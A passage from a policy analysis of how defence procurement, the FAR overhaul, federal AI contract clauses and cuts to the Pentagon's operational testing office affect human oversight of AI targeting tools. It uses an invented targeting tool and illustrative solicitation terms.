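| Anthropic's two restrictions | No lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans | Some human role in lethal force, but no tools for it |
| OpenAI's references to law and policy | Existing rules on weapons, surveillance and intelligence | Perhaps the department's own rules on displays and training |
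| OpenAI's surveillance amendment | No intentional domestic surveillance | Nothing specific |
| OpenAI's safety stack | Software that can block some uses | No stop control of the operator's own |

Anthropic's restriction on lethal autonomous warfare comes closest to requiring human oversight. But the tool would probably comply because a person makes the final decision on every target it proposes, even if that person approves each one within seconds. The reported use of Claude to propose targets in Iran shows how much targeting work can go on under such a restriction. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, so it could not tell whether a crew reviewed the targets carefully or just clicked through the list.

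OpenAI's reference to policy on autonomous weapons could offer more protection. If it covers Directive 3000.09, it includes that directive's requirements for readable interfaces and trained operators. The words "as they exist today" might even preserve the 2023 text for OpenAI's models after the rewrite President Trump ordered in June. That would be considerable protection, but the disclosed terms do not show how it would work, and the directive's duties fall on the department. OpenAI would have to discover a breach and be willing to confront a major customer about it.

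Terms written with operators in mind might instead require the vendor to supply error rates for each kind of target, a list of requests the model tends to refuse, and notice of changes in time to retrain crews. Amodei told negotiators that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". An operator needs the same knowledge to decide when to reject a target. The companies may have agreed in unpublished terms to share this knowledge, but sharing it played little part in the public dispute.

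### The case for shaping design through procurement

Supporters of procurement as a form of governance think it can do the most good through such terms. Goussac and Boulanin, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), argue that procurement can put legal duties and policy commitments into practice, "but only if deliberately structured to do so". The best opportunity comes before the military asks for bids, when it can turn a principle into a testable contract requirement. The contract then determines what the supplier must deliver, what it must prove and who answers for which failures.

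They want governments to publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and test methods. Suppliers could then build these features in from the start instead of adding them later at greater cost. Clear expectations could also save time by reducing back-and-forth about what the buyer wants. If so, people who want faster procurement have a reason to support publishing them.

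The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) extends the argument to the tender. Its author, Anke Allenhöfer, is a lawyer at a defence technology company and a reserve officer in the German armed forces. She points out that developers choose training data, software architecture and the means of human oversight early, and that these choices are often difficult and expensive to change later. The law of armed conflict sets standards for attacks but does not specify how an engineer should design a screen. A buyer can turn those standards into design requirements while the design can still change.

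Allenhöfer would disqualify products that failed a mandatory legal requirement and award extra points for features such as traceability and explainability, which would improve the chances of companies that invested in them. In a competition for the targeting tool, the buyer could exclude any product that didn't let operators reject a target, and give more points to one that showed its evidence clearly.

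She also wants contracts to continue these duties after delivery. If retraining changed a system beyond a set threshold, the government would repeat its legal review, and the supplier would have to cooperate and make any required changes. She starts from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review new weapons. The United States has not ratified that protocol, but Directive 3000.09 has its own legal review requirements, which a contract could support in the same way.

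Her economic argument is that companies will invest in responsible design only if buyers consistently reward it. If several large military buyers used similar criteria, manufacturers might apply them to everything they sell. Large buyers could also discourage responsible design. The Pentagon is one of the largest, and its January criteria give companies more reason to have engineers work on quick releases than on a good stop control.

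Both works are mainly arguments about what procurement could do. Goussac and Boulanin drew on documents, interviews and a workshop, and found it hard to establish how states that had sped up their purchases were carrying out their commitments on responsible AI. Neither shows that better tender criteria have led to better oversight in the field.

### What each side concedes, and what a statute could add

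Allenhöfer accepts that procurement cannot replace regulation, because only regulation can set durable and uniform standards. She thinks procurement can fill the gap until binding rules exist, and afterwards add detail that general rules cannot provide. She also expects companies to neglect responsible design if buyers care mainly about cost, schedule and technical performance. Goussac and Boulanin acknowledge that officials may lack the technical knowledge to question suppliers' claims, and that companies may keep relevant information secret.

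Tillipman does not dismiss everything in a vendor's agreement. She thinks technical controls may achieve what contract terms cannot, and she notes that the Constitution and surveillance statutes bind the government whatever a contract provides. She objects to leaving the major questions to negotiators, a position compatible with using contracts to specify a display or a test.

A statute would solve some of the problems she describes better than others. It would apply no matter which vendor the department chose, and a Secretary could not waive it unless Congress allowed waivers. Opponents could also take part in the debate before it passed. But officials would still interpret it during an operation, and a court might not hear a complaint until long afterwards, if at all. A law that required only "appropriate" human judgment would leave almost as much room for disagreement as the directive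 does. Congress could narrow that room with precise wording, regular audits or conditions on funding.

Legislation also has drawbacks. Congress works slowly, and a definition of autonomy that suits today's models may soon be out of date. The majority might also choose permissive rules, which would be more legitimate than a vendor's restrictions but not necessarily safer. Defenders of the "any lawful use" contract term can reasonably say that it would work well with a good statute, since a use that Congress prohibited would no longer be lawful.

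The details of supervision are harder to legislate. Congress could require every AI targeting tool to let its operator suspend a class of targets, and require the department to test that control with an ordinary crew. It could not sensibly decide where the control goes on the screen or how many seconds a suspension may take to reach every screen. The programme office would have to specify those details in the contract. If it didn't, the unit could receive a tool that met the statute but was difficult to stop.

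## Whether the Federal Acquisition Regulation and AI clauses should require human oversight

A programme office drafting those contract details might look for a model in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). The FAR has planning rules on warranties, spare parts and energy conservation, but almost nothing on the people who will operate what the government buys. Since April 2025, the White House, the General Services Administration (GSA) and the Pentagon have issued terms or guidance for buying AI. These deal mostly with data, accuracy and political neutrality.

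### What planners have to write down

*Contents of written acquisition plans* (2026), a section of the codified FAR, lists thirty numbered subjects. Several could cover the targeting tool's crew. The planner must specify the capabilities required, discuss technical risks, describe the test programme and explain how the factors for judging bids relate to the aims of the purchase. A catch-all entry covers "any other matters germane to the plan". But no entry mentions operators, human factors, training or AI, so a planner could complete all thirty without finding out who will operate the tool.

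The list does include one kind of user need, which is accessibility for people with disabilities. For information technology, the plan must identify the accessibility standards that apply and list any exempt items. A general rulebook can therefore protect users without specifying how a screen should look, by citing an outside technical standard and requiring the planner to account for exceptions.

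However, the accessibility law exempts national security systems. The FAR's definition of these (reproduced in law firm Schwabe's 2025 comparison of the old and new Part 39) includes equipment that is an integral part of a weapon and systems for the command and control of military forces. It excludes routine payroll, finance and logistics software. The targeting tool is almost certainly a national security system, which would also put it outside some of the government's AI rules.

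The defence supplement adds little here. Its section on the *Contents of written acquisition plans* is a single sentence referring planners to PGI 207.105, in the department's companion volume of procedures and guidance. Counsel Stack's *Part 207 — Acquisition Planning* shows a section headed "Human research", but it covers the protection of people who take part in studies, not the design of equipment for its users.

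### What the rewrite removes

According to Wright, President Trump's overhaul of the FAR aims to cut every rule that Congress has not explicitly required by statute. The FAR Council, which maintains the regulation, began by issuing model "class deviations", replacement texts that agencies can use before the formal rule changes. Virtually all agencies have adopted them, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), and the government's *FAR Overhaul* page lists DoD among those using the new Part 1.

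Formal rulemaking started on 23 June 2026 with four proposed rules. Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) reports that four more, out of a planned 12, followed on 18 September. Neither set gave a date for final rules. Until those appear, the codified text and its replacement coexist.

The replacement drops the list of thirty subjects. Schwabe's *Part 7—Acquisition Planning* (2025), which compares the two texts, shows the section as "[Reserved]". According to GovCIO Media's *OMB Seeks Public Comment on Landmark Federal Acquisition Overhaul*, a one-page tip sheet replaces the five-page rule, and agencies may use oral plans where appropriate. High-risk contracts still need a written plan. The planner must still form a team, with members "such as contracting, small business, fiscal, legal, and technical personnel", and must add the combatant commander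 if the contractor will work in a designated operational area. The examples do not include operators, but the planner may invite them.

The old list gave operators no explicit protection, but it did prompt planners to describe risks and tests, which might have led them to think about the crew. The new text drops those prompts. It also leaves each agency head to set planning criteria, so the department could add a heading on operators without waiting for the FAR Council.

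Much of the non-statutory material moves to guidance such as the *FAR Companion*, which "contains no mandates" and is not meant to be grounds for a protest, a losing bidder's formal challenge. If a later edition recommended trials with operators, a programme office could ignore the advice and no bidder could use it to contest the award.

The rules on describing needs remain short and general. The *FAR Overhaul* text of Part 10 requires agencies to "describe their legitimate needs", and the June proposal moves such market research rules into Part 7. An official training document quoted in Thompson Hine's *FAR Part 11* says the new Part 11 is meant to "avoid overly prescriptive specifications that limit competition".

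Avoiding prescriptive specifications need not hurt operators. A contract could require that an operator be able to suspend a class of targets within ten seconds and let the bidder design the control, rather than specify a red button in the top right corner of the screen. The *FAR Overhaul* text of Part 11 also keeps a section on voluntary consensus standards, under which a programme could cite a document such as the SAE standard on human systems integration.

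The FAR also bars agencies from contracting out inherently governmental functions, which include the command of military forces. This rule covers work that contractors do, not software that soldiers operate, so it is hard to argue that a company whose software selects targets is performing part of that function. The June proposal would make that argument harder by moving the rule to the part on service contracts.

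A new oversight clause would also face periodic review. Under the proposed rules, the FAR Council would review the regulation with public input at least every four years, according to the White House budget office (OMB, 2026). Clauses not required by statute or executive order would be candidates for removal, but each would stay in force until a further rulemaking removed it.

### The AI terms issued so far

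OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, guides agencies on buying AI but excludes AI that they acquire as part of a national security system. It therefore covers the Defense Department's invoice software but not a targeting tool. The exclusion matters because a companion memo, M-25-21, requires agencies that use "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that strongly affects people's rights or safety, to train its operators and provide for human oversight and intervention. A civilian office that uses AI to help decide on benefits must follow these government-wide requirements, while a military unit that uses AI to help choose targets has to rely on the department's own instructions.

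A later White House memo did make some contract terms mandatory, but on a different subject. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires every new solicitation for a large language model (LLM) to include terms on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and advises agencies to add them to existing contracts where practicable. The guidance excludes models used on national security systems, according to Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*.

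The Pentagon's contracting office implemented this guidance in a memo dated 20 October 2026. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates: a form on which the office that needs the AI selects transparency requirements, standard language for solicitations, and contract terms for the statement of work. Components must comply with the White House principles but can tailor the wording to the risk of each purchase. The memo went to the military departments, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, among others, so its recipients include people who buy AI for combat. It is less clear whether the terms apply to a particular targeting tool, given the White House exclusion.

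Harper doesn't mention anything in the templates about operators' controls or training. One of the underlying principles could still help a crew whose radar and imagery disagree, because it requires a model to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. But the principle covers an LLM's answers to questions, and the part of the tool that marks launchers on a map may be another kind of model.

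The memo is also evidence that the department can supply ready-made AI terms. The department issued these terms about 15 months after the president's order on neutrality, whereas its Responsible AI acquisition toolkit was still unfinished after more than three years. It could write a fourth template, on operators, in the same form and send it to the same offices.

GSA's clause comes closer to addressing oversight. It took effect on 19 October 2026 as a deviation from GSA's own acquisition regulation, with formal rulemaking to follow, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It applies where an LLM is a material feature of the purchase and handles government data. The law firm Alston & Bird noted that GSA designed the summer draft for government-wide contracts such as the Federal Supply Schedule. Defence offices can order through these contracts, so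 the clause may cover some of the AI they buy. It would not cover a targeting tool the department bought directly or under an other transaction, unless someone added the clause to the agreement.

Two of its provisions affect people who use the model. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government "retains the right to suspend use of the LLM at any time", a broader right than in the June draft. The contractor must also notify the government within seven days of a material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails or degrades its performance.

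Neither provision gives the operator a control. The right to suspend settles a possible dispute between the government and the company, but a sergeant on night duty needs a button or switch. A week is also a long time for a busy crew. If the tool made forty recommendations an hour around the clock, it would make 6,720 in seven days, and the crew might judge all of them by its experience of the older version.

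Public debate on the clause mostly left out these points. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Tillipman and civil liberties groups discuss bias and the protection of government data. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Later in October, industry and legal experts called for the FAR Council to set standards for AI, but *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (Federal News Network, 2026) describes the gap as a missing rule on how agencies use AI to evaluate bids.

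### Whether a general rulebook is the right place

The FAR covers purchases as different as office chairs and fighter aircraft. An oversight clause that suited every AI product bought under it would probably have to be as vague as "the contractor shall provide for appropriate human oversight", which a company could satisfy with a sentence in its manual. A more exact clause would be wrong for many purchases. For example, a ten-second time limit for suspending a class of targets makes sense for the targeting tool but not for software that sorts invoices. The sponsor and the programme office, unlike the FAR Council, know how fast the crew must act.

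A FAR clause would also miss many of the most important purchases, because it would not normally cover other transactions. It could miss commercial products too, even under standard contracts. Each of the June proposals includes a table showing which clauses belong in commercial contracts and which the prime contractor must pass down to its subcontractors. If the table left out an oversight clause, the clause might never bind the firm that trained the model.

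These are strong objections to a detailed FAR clause, but programmes may still not specify operators' needs on their own. By law, a defence solicitation must state the significant factors for judging bids and their relative importance, and officials must choose the winner solely on those factors. If usability is not among them, a bidder that pays for it gets no credit, which is the problem Ratanaphruks describes. A common requirement would remove that disadvantage, because every bidder would have to pay for usability.

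The administration's approach to neutrality also weakens the argument that technical matters should be left to each programme. It considered neutrality important enough to require terms on it in every new LLM solicitation, and left the details to adaptable templates. It could do the same for the ability to stop a system.

Carol Smith, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, takes a middle position in *Augmenting Intelligence* (2025), a paper for Navy acquisition teams. She calls current acquisition guidance a strong foundation but "not sufficient" for technologies such as generative AI. She recommends that, before the purchase, end users try each candidate product where they normally work, after only a short introduction. They should be able to do the core tasks, interpret the output and tell whether the system is working. If they can't, she says the team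 should reject the product and try the next one. A clickable prototype may be enough for the trial.

In a small experiment, Smith's institute found that a computer vision system trained to identify tanks in lush green terrain was not useful in a desert. Bidders might not disclose such a failure, but a crew trying the product where they would use it would have a fair chance of finding it. Smith bases her advice on research and experience, but she does not test whether such trials lead to better purchases. She also excludes weapons and other extremely high-risk systems because she considers these methods too light for them. A targeting tool would need at least this much testing, and probably much more.

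A short rule in the defence supplement would avoid the worst problems of a FAR clause. It could require any solicitation for AI that helps to select targets to include operator trials and a tested override, and let each programme set the figures. The department could publish the wording as a template, so that agreements officers could also use it in other transaction agreements. The rule would still be non-statutory, so the Barrier Removal Board could waive it and the next rewrite of the regulations could remove it.

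### An illustrative solicitation

The terms below are an illustration for the invented targeting tool. They do not come from a real solicitation, and a real programme would have to set its own figures.

| Subject | What the solicitation requires | How the department checks it |
|---|---|---|
| User trials | Each finalist supplies a working version. Crews from the receiving unit use it for four eight-hour shifts, at forty recommendations an hour | Testers plant errors in one recommendation in ten and count how many the crews reject, and how many correct ones they reject by mistake |
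| Tested override | One operator can suspend a class of targets. Within ten seconds, proposals of that class leave every connected screen and queue; a disconnected screen shows a warning | The tool starts to fail during a trial, without notice, and the crew has to suspend the class |
| Training materials | The vendor supplies error rates by target type and conditions, with practice cases that include wrong recommendations | New operators complete the practice cases before they use the tool on operations |
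| Decision logs | The tool records each proposal, the evidence on screen, the model version, and the operator's action and its timing. The government owns the records | Testers pick ten decisions and reconstruct them from the logs |
| Retraining after updates | The vendor gives 14 days' notice of a new model, with old and new error rates. The government may refuse it and keep the old one | If the error rate for any target type rises by more than two percentage points, crews retrain before the switch |

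The 14 days' notice would fit within Hegseth's 30-day target for new models, but only barely if the crews need new training. The unit would also receive the notice before the change, which GSA's seven-day term does not guarantee.

If commanders used the logs mainly to punish mistakes, crews who knew they were being timed might open every source image just to appear careful. But without logs, nobody could tell a unit that examines its targets from one that approves each of them after two seconds.

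A longer trial measures more precisely how often crews catch errors. One shift produces 320 recommendations, 32 of them with planted errors. If the crew rejects 26 of those 32, it scores 81%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 91%. The same score over four shifts, 104 out of 128, narrows that range to roughly 74% to 87%. The real uncertainty is somewhat greater, because one tired operator can miss several errors in a row. If the target is for crews to catch at least 70% of errors, a score of 81% from a single shift can't show whether they meet it.

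Trials cost money, and small firms may struggle to provide a working version before they have a contract. Smith concedes that this can be hard for vendors but thinks it reasonable when the buyer is making a substantial investment. The department could pay finalists to take part, as it can when buying competing prototypes.

### How the weight given to usability changes the winner

Suppose two companies bid for the tool and each bid is scored out of 100, again with invented numbers. Bid A scores 90 for detection, 90 for price and 60 for usability in the crew trials. Bid B scores 80 for detection, 80 for price and 90 for usability.

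| Weight given to usability | Bid A | Bid B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87 | 81 | A |
| 20% | 84 | 82 | A |
| 30% | 81 | 83 | B |

Bid A leads by 10 points on both detection and price but trails by 30 on usability. The two bids tie when usability counts for 25% of the total, however the office divides the rest. An office that gave usability 10% could truthfully say it had evaluated the operators' needs, but those needs would not have affected which bid won.

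Defence evaluators usually rate bids in words such as "good" or "acceptable" and rank the factors by importance, so they don't calculate this exact sum. But their method has the same result when usability ranks last.

If the solicitation instead rejected any bid scoring below 70 for usability, A would lose no matter how usability was weighted. A minimum score suits features that the crew cannot do without, such as the override, because a lower price does not make up for a tool that nobody can stop. But setting many minimums might leave the office with no bidders.

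In this example, however, giving usability a heavier weight leads the department to pay more for a model that is worse at finding launchers, and a missed launcher can kill people. The sponsor is better placed than the FAR Council to judge how much detection to give up for a better display. A rule could therefore require programmes to score usability without fixing its weight.

Scoring detection and usability separately may mislead the office. Suppose A's model is wrong in 5% of its recommendations and B's in 10%. In a shift with 320 recommendations, A makes 16 errors and B makes 32. If A's crew catches half of them and B's crew catches 90%, eight wrong targets get past A's crew and about three get past B's. B is then safer despite its less accurate model, provided that its crew does not also reject many real launchers. The office could find this out only if it measured the crew and the tool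 together, and it could choose B for that reason only if the solicitation had made the joint result an evaluation factor.

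## Whether faster buying leaves room for operator feedback and testing

A programme office with a tight deadline may not have time to test a targeting tool with a crew over four shifts. But quick releases can also help the crew, because users see the software while its developers can still change it easily. Ratanaphruks compared ten military software programmes to see whether faster, more flexible buying goes together with more attention to users. Her results suggest that it does, but her evidence is more on how the department bought and built the software than on how well people could use it. Independent testers are supposed to provide evidence of usability, and Hegseth has cut their main office sharply since May 2025.

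### Ten programmes scored from public sources

Seven of the ten programmes belong to the Army, two to the Air Force and one to the Navy. They include both pilot projects and established programmes, and some combine software with hardware. Ratanaphruks scored them using press releases, public reports and independent articles.

She looked for attention to users in the purchase, the developers' daily practice and the finished product. The criteria for the purchase include whether the contract requires human factors work and whether the pathway lets the design change. Those for daily practice cover habits such as trying early versions on real users and having designers work alongside programmers. The finished product should be easy to learn and need few workarounds. She divided these criteria into five equally weighted dimensions and added up the scores. Four cover buying and building, and only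 one covers results, so a programme could earn most of its marks before anyone established that a tired soldier could use the software.

The three highest-scoring programmes were TITAN, the Army's SBMC/IVAS headset and KRADOS, an Air Force planning system. They used the middle tier or software pathway and other transactions. Their builders were either newer "defense tech" companies or what Ratanaphruks calls "augmented" traditional contractors. Rapid prototyping on the middle tier was a major difference between high- and low-scoring programmes, and programmes that began before the 2020s generally scored lower.

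TITAN (Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node), an AI-enabled ground station, is the closest of the ten to the invented targeting tool. Palantir won a $178 million Army deal for it in March 2024. TITAN has most of the features that Ratanaphruks associates with attention to users, including a fast pathway, a flexible agreement and a company that specialises in software.

AFATDS, the artillery command software that the Army modernised through regular sessions with soldiers, lacks several of those features but did well on development practice and results. Its contractors were more traditional, but human factors specialists took part. A programme can therefore involve its users without using a new kind of supplier.

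DCGS-A, an Army system for analysing intelligence, was among the lowest scorers. Its users found it frustrating, and some preferred commercial alternatives. Ratanaphruks says the Army has since largely dealt with these problems by adopting modern development methods and a vendor more focused on software. Analysts who keep a second program open because the official one is too slow give the programme office useful feedback, but only after the Army has paid for the official program.

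### How far the scores support the inference

Part of the main result follows from how Ratanaphruks built the score. She counts the pathway and type of agreement among the signs of attention to users, so a programme gets credit for rapid prototyping whether or not the prototypes changed anything for its users. This credit helps put such programmes near the top.

A fairer test is to compare scores on the four dimensions about buying and building with scores on the one about results. Ratanaphruks found that programmes that scored well on the four tended to score well on results too. There were only ten programmes, so a different judgment about one or two could weaken that tendency considerably. She says she found an association, not a cause.

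Age could account for some of the difference. Soldiers, reporters and auditors have had more time to complain about an older system, so a newer one with equally bad screens will look better in public sources. Ratanaphruks acknowledges this problem, and it makes TITAN's high score less informative.

DCGS-A also got a new vendor and new development methods at the same time, so it is unclear which change helped. Ratanaphruks thinks the headset would probably have scored lower before Anduril, a newer defence company, took over the work. If so, a programme's contractor or stage of development may matter as much as its pathway.

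Ratanaphruks is a strategy consultant to defence contractors, so she knows how companies bid, but she also has professional ties to an industry with a stake in how the department buys. She says her results are not a criticism of traditional contractors, and nothing in the study suggests that her job affected the scores. A second scorer from outside the industry would still have made the scores more convincing.

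A bigger weakness is the shortage of official test results. Operational testers watch ordinary units use a system in realistic conditions, so their reports are the best public check on usability, workload and training. Ratanaphruks lists such reports for four programmes: the headset, the Air Force's ABMS, and two Army command systems, CPCE and JBC-P. She lists none for TITAN, AFATDS or DCGS-A, the systems she uses to illustrate her main points. Her references on TITAN are an Army award notice, an Army profile and a news story about the contract. An award notice doesn't show whether a tired crew can find the stop control. Her references on DCGS-A are mostly press reports, plus an anonymous essay.

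GAO's review of testing policy supports her on the software pathway but not on the middle tier. The rules for the middle tier largely lacked practices such as repeated user feedback, even though that pathway raised scores considerably in her study.

Both findings could be right. Programmes sometimes do more for users than policy requires, as the B-52 engine programme did with its regular aircrew sessions. Ratanaphruks's scoring may also have given the middle tier credit for user contact that some programmes never arranged. Either way, a programme office shouldn't assume that choosing a fast pathway will provide feedback. It has to arrange sessions with users and leave developers time to act on what the users say.

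### The testing office since May 2025

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, partly to keep lawmakers informed about expensive weapons. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a memo dated 27 May, Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilian positions and ordered it to drop every function that was redundant or not required by statute. He said this was because an internal review had found work that did not support "operational agility or resource efficiency" and so slowed the delivery of good systems to troops. He expected the changes to save about $300 million a year.

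Much of the office's capacity came from contractors. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025), Hegseth also ended the work of most of its contract staff, between 100 and 200 people. He gave the office about a week to do it.

Counts of the earlier civilian workforce differ. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 positions, of which 106 were filled, while the breakdown by area in a June 2026 GAO audit adds up to 89. Both sources report the cut to 30, and by January 2026 the number had risen back to 45.

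The budget may fall further. The department has requested $112.4 million for operational test and evaluation in fiscal year 2027, about a third of what Congress provided for 2026, according to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). The budget's summary table gives no reason for the reduction, but the cut is consistent with Hegseth's forecast of savings. Over the same year, the department wants its total for research, development and testing to grow from $210 billion to $344 billion. The services run most operational tests, so the cut would mainly affect independent oversight of tests, and the smaller office would have many more new systems to oversee.

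| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian positions in GAO's breakdown | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025); 45 (January 2026) |
| Positions for land and expeditionary warfare | 19 (May 2025) | 4 (June 2025); 5 (January 2026) |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) |
| Annual funding | $348.7 million (2025); $336.1 million (2026) | $112.4 million (2027 request) |

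Land warfare, the area most likely to cover an Army targeting tool, had regained only one of its 15 lost positions by January. The office's list of programmes to oversee also shrank by about a third, but its staff shrank by more. In May 2025 the office had 62 positions in its four warfare areas, or roughly one for every four programmes on the 2024 list. By January 2026 it had 28, or one for every six on the 2025 list. The comparison is rough because some programmes need far more work than others and some positions may have been vacant.

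The office's action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, or both. They said this increased the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". According to GAO, a stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the loss of secure rooms made classified programmes harder to oversee.

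Undocumented shortfalls are particularly bad for operators. If testers report that a tool confuses fuel trucks with launchers in snow, the unit can train for the problem even if the developer never fixes it. Without the test, the crew may discover the fault during an operation or may never notice it.

The evidence of harm is still indirect. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, points out that GAO identified a risk, not a confirmed case of a faulty system reaching troops. Action officers also have an interest in keeping their office large, although that doesn't make them wrong about their workload. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes. Some programmes left the oversight list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation, a merger or completed testing, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight.

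### Programmes outside independent oversight

The clearest gap is in the middle tier. In fiscal 2024 the testing office received $10.6 million to oversee more of these programmes, but by February 2026 its list included only 15 of about 110, Scanlon reports. Action officers worried that the services could use the pathway to avoid tests that the law requires for other weapons, though they did not describe a known case. Ratanaphruks associates this pathway with attention to users, but an independent tester will often not be checking the results.

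The reorganisation also closed the directorate that handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, though the office set up new units for cyber and space. It abolished the posts of deputy directors, who had roughly the standing of a two-star general when they dealt with the services. Some action officers now do the deputies' work on top of their own. A general may be more likely to overrule a junior official who warns, even correctly, that a crew cannot keep up with a targeting tool.

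Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cuts "reckless and damaging". Senator Elizabeth Warren's office wrote to Hegseth that the department had refused to give Congress any study justifying them. The letter also cites press reports that the cuts were retaliation for the testing office's decision to oversee Golden Dome, the president's missile defence project. Those reports do not prove a motive. If the department released its review, Congress could see which functions the department considered redundant and whether any involved operators. The testing office owed Congress a report on the effects of the reorganisation, and by May 2026 it had missed the deadline.

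Outsiders also now have less information about weapons testing. The office removed its public reports from its website, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The department said this was to strengthen operational security. In mid-August, POGO, a government watchdog, found that the annual reports were still on the department's site but no longer linked, and it published its own copies.

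The security argument has some force, since a public list of a weapon's faults could help an enemy. But the department could withhold the sensitive details and still publish findings on training and workload. Researchers doing studies like Ratanaphruks's need those findings to judge whether a programme that scored well on user contact produced software that people could use. Without published findings, public evidence on new systems would come largely from the services that want to field them and the companies that want to sell them.

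### What the law requires and how it may change

A major programme still may not go beyond low-rate production until it has completed initial operational testing, according to the statute reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*. That rule suits aircraft and missiles, which factories first build in small numbers. It would probably not stop a targeting tool on the software pathway from reaching users before such testing, because a programme office can give software to a thousand users without manufacturing anything.

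Congress has been loosening other testing rules. In *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, a Stimson Center commentary, Gledhill argued that the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, then still a bill, would roll back tests of whether a contractor's promises are technically feasible and its product suits the military's needs. The bill would also reduce the cost data that companies must disclose. Some lawmakers defended the changes as a way to "improve efficiency" and "unleash innovation".

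Her warning about suitability matters most for operators. A model can find launchers as accurately as its maker promised and still be no use to a unit that has two trained people per shift instead of four. A demonstration run by the company's own engineers is unlikely to reveal this problem.

The 2026 provisions did not create a general exemption from testing. According to War on the Rocks, section 218 makes alternative testing pathways available to certain software and fast-moving programmes but does not guarantee access. Lawmakers also added oversight to some test programmes. An alternative pathway could be better for operators if it replaced one late test with several earlier ones.

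The next NDAA may tie that alternative more closely to software. The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in a text dated 8 December, includes its own section 218 on "improving the requirement" for the alternative pathway. A Senate committee provision with the same title, on the legislation website Bill Sponsor, would replace the 2026 act's phrase about "software and covered hardware" with a reference to the Software Acquisition Pathway. If the House wording does the same, section 218 would matter directly to the targeting tool's programme office. The Senate provision does not mention operators or set a standard for testing with them, so it would leave those choices to the department.

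Section 212 of the House bill covers the testing office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. An earlier committee version, also on Bill Sponsor, would have required "a sufficient number" of deputies, all from the Senior Executive Service, the government's top career grade. That would restore some of the rank the office lost in 2025, but not the action officers who read the test plans, and deputies can't do much without staff. Lawmakers added the provision on annual reports after the committee version, perhaps because the department had taken the reports off its website.

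It is less clear whether the bill resolves other problems that GAO raised. GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee middle tier programmes, but no section title in the bill's research and testing part mentions them. GAO also asked about a government repository for test data, which a contractor currently manages. Section 217 provides for a repository, but in the committee version it was a directory of test sites. A programme office could use it to find a snowy test range, but not to learn how an earlier targeting tool performed there.

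### The staff who buy and check

Besides independent testers, a programme needs people who can write the trial into the contract and understand the results well enough to reject a release. The Procurement Roundtable's *Institutional Amnesia And The Neglect Of The Federal Acquisition Workforce*, a July 2025 commentary, argues that governments keep rewriting procurement rules while neglecting the staff who apply them. Cuts that Congress began ordering in 1989 eventually shrank the defence acquisition workforce by about half. In 2007 a federal panel still found a severe shortage of procurement staff with five to 15 years' experience.

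The commentary also cites a 2024 GAO finding that contractors led most of the department's software programmes, which had struggled to hire and keep enough people with software expertise. In a contractor-led programme, the company may organise the user sessions, choose who attends and summarise what they say. The government needs at least one person who can read the raw comments and notice what the summary left out.

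The administration added to these shortages in 2025 when it offered early retirement and ordered layoffs across the government, citing efficiency. Air Force figures give a rough idea of the scale, though they cover all types of civilian jobs. *Air Force, Space Force Seek 6,000 Civilian Hires*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the department's fiscal 2026 budget request cut about 5,700 full-time civilian jobs in the two services. A year later, the department asked for money to hire more than 6,000 people, with about 70% of the new jobs meant to fill vacancies created by the administration's cost-cutting.

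The department can evidently reverse a cut, but replacing the lost experience takes longer. A new contracting officer may take years to learn which terms a vendor will resist and which ones a crew will later miss if they are left out. Meanwhile, the FAR overhaul leaves more to that officer's judgment and less to fixed rules.

### What speed helps and what it puts at risk

The older way of buying was very slow and did not guarantee good testing for operators. In June 2025, GAO found that the expected average time to deliver a first capability was about 12 years across 79 major programmes, up from about 10 years across 82 programmes in 2019. An artillery sergeant who commented on a design in the first year might have retired before anyone used it. Short releases deal with this delay well. If the targeting tool's developers meet a crew every four weeks, they have about a dozen chances in the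 first year to fix problems such as a confusing symbol or a slow map.

Such meetings have limits as evidence. Crews who attend every month learn the tool's quirks, so they become less like the soldiers who will receive it. They can also comment only on what they see. If the tool misses eight of 40 launchers during a trial, the crew sees 32 correct markers and may be satisfied. A tester who placed the launchers knows about the other eight and can check whether they were all under camouflage nets.

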